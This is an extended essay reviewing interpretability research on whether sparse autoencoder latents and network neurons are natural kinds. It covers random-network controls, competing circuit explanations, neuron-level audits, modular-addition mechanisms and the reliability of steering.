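Another test is to randomise the network instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, then trained TopK autoencoders on their activations. In the larger models, a language model's descriptions of the latents were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. Accuracy fell almost to chance only when they gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that the input had no consistent structure.

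The latents from random networks were not imaginary, but most of them responded to only one word or a few. Text is already sparse, because any particular word is absent from most sentences, and random weights don't destroy this. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z lists which words are present and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random table of weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same and just as sparse, so an autoencoder can find the words again. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy networks that random layers can make activations even sparser. In trained networks, by contrast, the latents became less tied to particular words in later layers, but the usual scores did not capture this effect of training.

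In an earlier, informal test on Pythia-70M, by contrast, latents from the trained network looked much better than those from randomised networks. Most latents from the fully randomised network were active on more than a tenth of all words, with no obvious pattern, and the best responded to a single word such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, some latents responded to small families of words, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

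The two tests may conflict less than they seem. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random networks in small models, and Pythia-70M is the smallest they used. The informal test relied on people looking at latents, and a latent for "man" doesn't impress a person, though it does well on an automatic score because it is easy to describe. The type of autoencoder may also matter. Heap and colleagues' allowed 32 active latents at a time, so at most 320 of its tens of thousands of latents could be active on more than a tenth of words. If the earlier autoencoders had no such limit, they could produce many more latents of the kind that looked bad.

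### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, testing 10,000 points will produce about 500 false positives even when there is no real response at any of them.

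*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and recommends a standard remedy. Researchers should apply their method to many randomised copies of a network as well as to the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. A small p means that a random network would rarely do so well.

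The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but they never did significantly better than probes on random copies. Some probes did pass the test. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies, though only in the middle layers. When probes estimated the locations of places from their names in Pythia-160M, the last layers of the trained model clearly did better than random layers, even though the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which already contained a lot of geographic information.

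Comparison with random networks can therefore expose a false discovery, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both do better on the trained network than on the random copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this lack of identifiability as the more serious problem, and illustrates it with a tiny network. Two internal units, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers delete B, the network still gives the right output, so they could conclude that A produces it. If they delete A instead, they could conclude that B does. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

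Intervening on the units can distinguish between these explanations. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which the explanation that mentions only B doesn't predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A. The remaining explanation is that both units are connected to the output and either is enough to activate it. So whether an explanation is identifiable depends on which experiments researchers run as well as on the network.

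### Eighty-five circuits for one task

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations of trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that gave the right answers on their own. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons of each circuit as logical steps such as AND and OR.

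They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that might carry out each step. A match required that intervening on a step of the algorithm have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This result is more troubling than the 85 circuits because it shows that some interventions can also fail to settle which algorithm the network uses.

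As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but in the network with units A and B, the two rival circuits were incomplete descriptions of one arrangement. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so it barely constrains what a neuron might be doing. When they trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. Language models perform far more tasks but are also far larger, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

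Researchers can't list every circuit in a large network, so they estimate how important each part is from a sample of inputs and keep the parts that score highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the resulting circuit depends on this procedure as well as on the model. A different sample or cut-off can produce a different circuit from the same weights.

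### Nothing to find, or a poor instrument?

A sceptic can argue that networks have no natural divisions and that the methods impose the divisions researchers find. This would be a simple explanation for why researchers find features in random networks, get good scores from partly random dictionaries, and find many circuits where there should be one.

A realist can reply that an autoencoder's failure to find true features doesn't show that there are none, just as a broken thermometer doesn't show that temperature isn't real. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data contained exactly 3,200 true features, yet most of the autoencoders missed nearly all of them. Buckner's warning about artefacts also applies, since a pattern that depends partly on the instrument can still carry information about what the instrument measures.

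The realist is right that the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow. But if a random dictionary can also get good scores, then realists can't use those scores as evidence for features either, and much of the case for features found by autoencoders has rested on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about algorithms. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that favours that algorithm over the alternatives.

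To separate the two readings, researchers need a method that passes two controls on networks like the one they want to study. First, it should recover known units from a network built to contain them, where the units vary realistically in how common they are and how often they occur together. Second, in a randomised copy of the ordinary network, it should find only the structure that comes from the text. If a method passed both controls, finding a definite set of features in the ordinary network would be good evidence for the realist, and finding none would be good evidence for the sceptic, at least against features of the kind the method can detect.

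An interpretability researcher's post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …*, considers a hypothetical language model that never saw Wikipedia in training. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations for Wikipedia pages might well produce a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, although the model had no reason to set aside a direction for it. As a further check, the post proposes mixing five real latents with five made-up directions that have similar properties, and asking whether researchers can pick out the real ones using the model but not the dataset. If they can't, the latents may describe the text rather than the network.

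TopK autoencoders have come close to passing the first control, but only on artificial data in which every feature was equally common. When Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders on random networks, the usual scores for the larger models were almost the same as for trained networks.

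## Are the network's own neurons the natural units?

Researchers have to choose an autoencoder's size, loss and seed before they train it. They could avoid these choices by studying the neurons, which are already part of the network. Most interpretability researchers had given up on neurons by 2023, but several groups returned to them in 2026.

### Why neurons are not like other directions

A language model keeps a running total of its layers' outputs, known as the residual stream. Each layer contains an MLP block, whose neurons take their input x from the stream. In the simplest design, the neurons' activations are

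h = ReLU(Wx)

and the block adds Vh to the stream, where W and V are tables of learned weights. Many recent models use a smoother function than the ReLU and multiply the result by a second number, but they still do this for each neuron separately.

The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a claim to be the natural units that other directions lack. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before the ReLU, which changes them to (1, 0). Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotate them back afterwards. The first rotation changes (1, −1) to (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves this unchanged because neither number is negative, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), and the network computes something different. In general, the only changes of axes that the next set of weights can reverse are reordering the neurons and multiplying their values by positive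 numbers. A word embedding has no ReLU between the rotation and its reversal, so one can rotate its axes freely.

Cat and cat+car differ in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of sparsity penalty. After a ReLU layer, a network with a cat neuron and a car neuron can distinguish some pictures that a network with neurons for their sum and difference cannot. In the second network, a car alone gives a sum of 1 and a difference of −1, which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). A faint cat and an equally faint car, at 0.5 each, also give (1, 0).

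Researchers call such axes a privileged basis because the architecture encourages features to line up with them, though it doesn't force them to. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could give its features directions at right angles to one another, with no superposition, and still align none of them with a neuron. Every neuron would then be polysemantic. Only experiments can show whether a trained network's features lie along its neurons.

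Researchers gave up on neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 an Anthropic study scored the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

### Small circuits of neurons

One reason to prefer autoencoders was that they seemed to explain a model's behaviour with far fewer parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that could account for this difference.

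They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, kept the units with the highest scores, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with every unit averaged) / (preference of the whole model − preference with every unit averaged).

If the whole model scores "are" 4 points above the alternative, the circuit scores it 3.8 points above, and the gap vanishes when every unit is set to its average, then faithfulness is 0.95. The opposite check was to set only the circuit's units to their averages and see whether the gap disappeared.

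About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, which is about as many units as autoencoders needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used an MLP block's outputs instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating contributions closed the rest of the gap.

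The hundredfold difference is the most relevant result for natural kinds. The axes of a block's output are arbitrary, since no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time, and they do much worse than the neurons. The comparison is imperfect because a block has more neurons than outputs, but we would expect this result if features tend to line up with a privileged basis. The small size of the circuits is weaker evidence, because a neuron with five unrelated functions could contribute to subject-verb agreement through just one of them.

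Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions.

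The six groups match those that other researchers had found with a learned dictionary in a different model. This is encouraging by Wimsatt's standard, because both the model and the method changed. But Arora and colleagues knew the six categories in advance and chose the 23 neurons by hand, which makes a match more likely.

### The cat and car neuron again

Cammarata goes further and argues that the famous examples of polysemantic neurons were mistakes. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described one InceptionV1 neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that he now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The whiskers and fur in the original images came from the method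 that generated them, which drifted towards animals because the training pictures contained so many.

"V shape" is better than "cat or car" in the same way that "phosphorus" is better than "phosphorus or sandwiches". Someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted that it responds to a fireboat. The cat legs fit the new description less obviously, unless a pair of legs counts as a V. The new description would be more convincing if researchers used it to predict the neuron's responses to pictures they hadn't yet tried.

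Cammarata also reinterprets the other example in *Zoom In*, in which the network seemed to store its car signal among dog neurons. Cammarata argues that those neurons detect whether something faces the camera squarely and has symmetrical sides, as dogs and cars in photographs often do. Cammarata adds that if the network were storing the car signal there, a later part of the network would have to read it back out of those neurons, and that none does.

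His broader claim rests on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have large negative or positive activations, so he counts each neuron as two poles and examines them separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before it is excluded, as the Titanic neuron showed.

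### Offshoots

Cammarata calls the growth of offshoots recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

Superposition would explain the same neuron as an arbitrary combination of things that seldom occur together. To see what a network does with too few neurons, Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Cammarata reports that all ten neurons were interpretable but broader than the original ones. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

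This is evidence against arbitrary mixing in that layer, but the layer is an easy case because curves appear in nearly every photograph, and features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues overlapped only when they were rare. Cammarata's results for the last layer are more impressive because that layer deals with rarer things. When he retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Versions of the network that differed 300-fold in size were also broadly interpretable.

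"Related" may be too easy a standard to meet. 高 gives the example of a neuron for rapeseed flowers that grows to cover yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, but so would steps between many other pairs of things. Rapeseed and broccoli could even be called related from the start, because both belong to the cabbage family.

The estimate of 90% would therefore mean more if raters also judged random mixtures of neurons, without knowing which responses came from real neurons. If they found a sensible connection in most of the random mixtures, their judgments of "related" would reflect their own ingenuity. Cammarata has better evidence than these connections, because he watched neurons grow their offshoots during training.

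### Predicting a neuron from its description

An accurate description of what a neuron does should also predict its behavior on new text. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. A shared expert is always active.

To test the effect of removing weak activations, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

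They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A language model that had read a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Removing a neuron damages the network's predictions, and replacing it with the estimated activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. A model given the descriptions could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

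The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is seldom about the Titanic, so even a rough description would do well. Descriptions of Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random dictionary were right 88% of the time on a similar test. The written text is much better evidence of projectibility, because a description that merely listed the passages researchers had already seen wouldn't show how to write one that exceeds them all.

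Tigges and colleagues allow that a neuron may have more than one meaning. They describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The two modes might be unrelated, or the second might be an offshoot of the first, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Because such judgments depend on what one regards as a single concept, Tigges and colleagues prefer to classify neurons by their role in the network's computation.

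### The neuron that adds "John"

A neuron's effect can be much simpler than the conditions that activate it. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined these contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research done at Anthropic.

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that is active when the model has to name either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". It looks polysemantic because password cracking and the New Testament have little else in common. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

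Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more scattered, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. The neurons involved still generally represented something related to that fact.

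Whether the John neuron is monosemantic depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes several criteria that researchers use, including whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits it and whether it plays a single causal role. The John neuron fails the first but seems to pass the other two. The paper argues that a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single variable that matters in the model's computation and dividing it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By that standard, responding to both Johns doesn't prevent the neuron from being monosemantic, as long as later layers treat its output the same way in both cases.

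That condition may not always hold. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that vary with context. A neuron could add one concept at a time, as Shone and Dunlap found, but different concepts on different occasions if later layers use different parts of its output vector.

The strength of the activation could matter too. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that made a language model do four different tasks when he added it at four different strengths. He searched for it on purpose, so the result shows that such directions can exist but not how common they are. The result is a problem for treating directions as the natural units, and possibly for treating neurons that way too, because a neuron also pushes the residual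 stream along one direction at varying strengths.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) suggests that something like this happens. It found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently responded to other concepts too, and that each concept's activations fell mostly into a separate range. If later layers treat those ranges differently, the natural unit might be a range of a neuron's activations. Cammarata's separation of positive and negative poles is a simple version of this.

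### Larger models and stranger prompts

The test with 320 neurons used only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated a version of it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token, instead of fixing the number of neurons.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

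| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers matter a great deal for reading a model's computation neuron by neuron, but less for the question of natural kinds. A protein has thousands more atoms than a water molecule, but its atoms belong to equally natural kinds. Similarly, a model that represents more information about a word may use more units to process it, each with one function.

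A more damaging finding from the same study is that sorting tokens can make neurons look selective. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But the router has already sorted the tokens, so an expert that receives only text about ships will contain neurons that seem specific to ships. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons in two models looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The study didn't check this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on which token is being sent.

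testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a similar worry about text in general. A network may look clean on ordinary prose and much less so on gibberish, on attempts to trick it, or on puzzles whose rules it has to learn from the prompt. These are also the cases in which people most need to know what a model is doing. Earlier work had already found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

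The worry is a form of Goodman's problem. A neuron that responds to voyages in every passage researchers have tried might respond to voyages everywhere, or only in ordinary prose and to something else in gibberish. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well. The support for a claim that neurons form stable clusters in Slater's sense therefore depends on how wide a range of text researchers have tested.

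### Units and kinds

Even if every neuron had exactly one job, this would not make each neuron a natural kind, because a neuron is an individual thing and a kind is a way of grouping things. *Zoom In* compared features to cells. A cell's membrane separates it from its neighbours whether or not a biologist is looking, but the membrane doesn't show how many types of cell there are. Similarly, the architecture determines where one neuron ends and the next begins, but not which neurons are of the same kind or which activations of a single neuron count as the same job.

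So far, people and language models have had to judge whether a neuron represents one concept or several. They decide, for example, whether Colorado and tornadoes are related, and whether "John" is one concept or two. Their judgments may well be good, but when two raters disagree, we can't tell who is right from where one neuron ends and another begins. Measurements of a neuron's effects are a better guide, though someone still has to decide how similar two effects must be to count as the same.

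Evidence that different networks have the same kinds of neuron is also mixed. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, at two sizes, and found close counterparts for only about 1% to 4% of neurons. If neurons in current models are interpretable but seldom recur, each network has real parts that are specific to it, and studying one network's neurons will teach us little about another's. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Cammarata thinks newer designs are easier to interpret, so the comparison would be worth repeating on small versions of a current model.

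Changing the size of a network raises the problem of detail again. In Cammarata's smaller image networks, one car neuron covers many kinds of car, while the larger ones have many neurons for specific cars instead. The designer's choice of width therefore affects the division, just as dictionary size affects the latents of an autoencoder. But networks of different widths are different objects, so each can have its own real parts, as a mouse and an elephant have different numbers of cells. When two dictionaries divide the *same* network in incompatible ways, at most one of them can match the units it computes with.

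A realist about neurons can accept all this, but must then give up the idea that neurons show how finely to divide cars into kinds. It is also a problem for Elhage and colleagues' definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. If car neurons keep splitting into more specific ones as networks grow, "car" meets the definition at one size but not at the next.

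Neurons can serve several purposes at once, which counts in their favour on Franklin-Hall's theory. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons that researchers had chosen for their activating text and output vectors. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models. A bottleneck category doesn't have to be the best choice for every purpose, so the better performance of specialised classifiers isn't a serious objection to neurons.

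Neurons still can't supply the units for a whole network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that language models probably compress extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons are that the stream has a much greater need for compression, because it carries information between all the layers, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons and Elhage and colleagues about the stream. But the stream has no privileged basis, so its architecture doesn't show researchers how to divide it into features. They would have to find the divisions in what the neurons write to the stream and read from it.

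## What holds a feature's properties together?

The "John" neuron shows that you can know what activates a unit without knowing what the unit does, and vice versa. If the unit belongs to a natural kind, there should be some reason why its triggers and its effects go together.

A feature that supports prediction would have to combine these properties:

1. what activates it
2. what it normally does to later layers and the output
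3. what happens when researchers raise or lower its activation on purpose
4. whether all of this stays the same on inputs that nobody has tried.

Boyd's theory also requires a mechanism that keeps the properties together. A small network that does arithmetic is the clearest place to look for one.

### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 9 = 4. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers (the design behind most language models) that add two numbers from 0 to 58, with sums starting again from zero at 59.

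The network places each number on a handful of circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the coordinates

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59.

These sines and cosines are the network's features. It then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer. On one circle, some wrong answers score nearly as high, but they differ from circle to circle, so adding up the scores makes the right answer stand out.

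To reach the angle w(a + b), the network first averages the points for a and b. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the angle still has to be doubled. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 is 8. Doubling either midpoint gives the right answer, 4, since twice 8 is 16, which is 4 on a clock. The hidden layer has to do this doubling with neurons that can only add up their inputs and apply a ReLU.

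### From multiplication to an integral

The first account, which Neel Nanda and colleagues gave in 2023, concerned a slightly different network that doesn't average its inputs in this way. They concluded that its hidden layer multiplies sines and cosines, because

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found the averaging and doubling method in networks that give both inputs the same fixed weight. This method became known as the "pizza", and the earlier one as the "clock". Both groups worked out what the hidden layer does by running every possible input, but this didn't show how the layer does it. Chan tried to explain how by suggesting that the neurons multiply by using squares.

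Yip and colleagues found what holds the properties together in the pizza networks by looking at the weights. In their main model, which has 512 hidden neurons, nearly every neuron works on just one circle. A single frequency explains more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs and more than 98% in their output weights. Each neuron is tuned to a particular midpoint and adds most to the score of the answer at twice that midpoint's angle.

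A clock with 12 evenly spaced neurons shows why this works. Suppose that the midpoint is at 2 o'clock. The five active neurons then contribute as follows (leaving out the midpoint's distance from the centre, which scales every contribution equally):

| Neuron tuned to | Activation | Answer it adds most to | Added to the score for 4 | Added to the score for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 o'clock | 0.50 | 12 | −0.25 | −0.43 |
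| 1 o'clock | 0.87 | 2 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 2 o'clock | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 3 o'clock | 0.87 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 4 o'clock | 0.50 | 8 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Total before rounding | | | 1.37 | 1.18 |

The right answer, 4, has the highest total. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over every angle φ to which a neuron could be tuned:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

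where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies the area of one rectangle under the curve. Twelve neurons already come close, since 1.37 times the width of each rectangle, π/6, is about 0.72 instead of 0.67. The ReLU is essential. Without it, the positive and negative parts of the integral would cancel, and every answer would score zero.

This account also explains a weakness of the method. If the two numbers are at 3 and 9 o'clock, their average is at the centre of the clock and has no angle to double. Yip and colleagues found that the network compensates for nearly opposite numbers by using additional circles at twice the main frequencies.

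### Do the neurons form a cluster?

These neurons meet most of the conditions unusually well. The inputs that activate a neuron show which angle it is tuned to, and that angle predicts how the neuron affects the score of every answer and what silencing it should do. Yip and colleagues used the integral to limit the layer's error without running all 3,481 possible inputs, which a list of the inputs and their results can't do.

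Every input in such a small task has already been tried, so a new network is a better test of prediction. The pattern held in another 150 transformers. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* also reports that first-layer neurons fit one simple formula, a sum of two waves, across different seeds, depths and designs, though later layers can combine these waves differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reconciles the conflicting accounts by ignoring how the weights compute each activation and grouping numbers that a neuron responds to similarly. As with the imaginary curve detectors, a more abstract description gives fewer kinds.

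The best candidates for kinds here are probably the families of neurons that share a frequency. The frequencies divide the neurons fairly cleanly, whereas the angles within a family are spread around the whole circle, so being tuned to 2 o'clock is more like having a particular temperature than belonging to a kind. A family can also double an angle, which no single neuron can do.

It is less clear what keeps a neuron's properties together. Its input weights determine what activates it, and separate output weights determine which answers it supports. Nothing in the trained network makes these two sets of weights match. If someone altered the output weights, the neuron would go on supporting the wrong answers, whereas an overheated body cools itself down. So if there is a homeostatic mechanism, it must have acted during training.

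### Beyond arithmetic

Language models lack most of what made this case tractable. Researchers knew the rule for modular addition before they examined the network, so they could recognise a trigonometric identity in its computation. There is no known formula for what a language model should write about Einstein. The small network also does only one task, while a language model does many.

Parts of the method may still appear elsewhere. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model with an addition module that represents numbers on circles with different periods. To add 6 and 8, the module computes the sum separately on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, getting 0, 4 and 4, and then combines the results. But this example is also arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether a feature for sadness or for legal language has a similarly tidy explanation.

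### Does a latent respond to new cases?

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at passages that activate it, but they seldom check how often it stays inactive on similar passages. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that activated the latent, which they call its sensitivity. The language model never saw a description of the latent, so a bad label couldn't affect the result.

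Tian and colleagues tested an autoencoder with a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. They describe this as many interpretable latents having poor sensitivity, though 82 is only about 6% of the 1,347.

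To check whether the language model had simply written bad imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 new passages that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real examples and unrelated text. People rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the real examples. So the latents were mostly missing cases that looked right to people. In some cases a narrower latent may have activated instead, as a latent for greyhounds might in place of one for dogs.

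Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. It also fell with size in all seven types of autoencoder tested. The latents in larger dictionaries are more specific, but they activate less reliably on the cases they seem to cover.

These averages are probably too high, because the test left out rare latents and those that often stopped responding when researchers shortened the original passages. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries. High sensitivity is also not enough to make a latent a natural kind, since a latent could respond to every passage about sadness and have no effect on what the model writes.

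### Coffee and coffins

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that latents in their model Claude 3 Sonnet had clear meanings and could steer its output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studying the activation and effects of latents together, using public autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

Their first example worked well. A coffee latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Without intervention, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When the researchers amplified the latent, the model wrote about coffee instead. When they suppressed it in a sentence about a Swedish breakfast, the model no longer mentioned coffee. It is at least reasonable to say that this latent has the first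 three properties.

Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin" and used words like "casket". Ronge and colleagues rightly count this against the claim that autoencoders find human concepts. But only the label is wrong. The latent's activation and effect fit each other, since both concern the letters "coff".

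Other latents were harder to interpret. One, labelled as drinks such as wine and coffee, did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Another, labelled as climate change, was active on nearly 97% of tokens. Slightly amplifying a tennis latent changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and the model mentioned tennis only when the researchers doubled the amplification.

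Similar labels were also poor evidence of similar latents. Five latents in layer 18 had labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label. Only two of the five latents responded most strongly to their own list. Three latents in different layers had identical labels but different activation patterns and different effects.

Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. Their main concern was whether people can rely on steering for safety, and a few failures may be enough to cast doubt on that. The proportion of failures matters more for whether features are natural kinds, because even good categories in biology have exceptions. It would be useful to know whether the layer 18 coffee latent is typical or unusually reliable.

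### What an intervention can establish

Researchers often use evidence about one property to support a claim about another. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, with a model's refusal to answer harmful requests as their example.

On the lowest rung, researchers observe that certain activations correlate with refusal. They can then predict refusal from those activations, but the model may not use them to refuse. An earlier layer might detect violent language and cause both the activations and the refusal. On the second rung, researchers change the activations and see whether the model refuses more often. If it does, the change matters for the prompts they tried, but they haven't shown that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist under a new trick for getting around refusal. The third rung concerns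 a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a request it answered if an activation had been different.

Most evidence for features comes from the first two rungs. A latent's label describes what activates it, and steering shows that it has an effect under certain conditions. Even interventions need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

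Joshi and colleagues consider the third rung largely out of reach without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic about part of it, because researchers can run the same prompt through the same network twice and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and no drug on the same morning. But researchers can't easily tell whether they changed only the model's judgement that the request is harmful, or also how the model represents the request's tone and subject.

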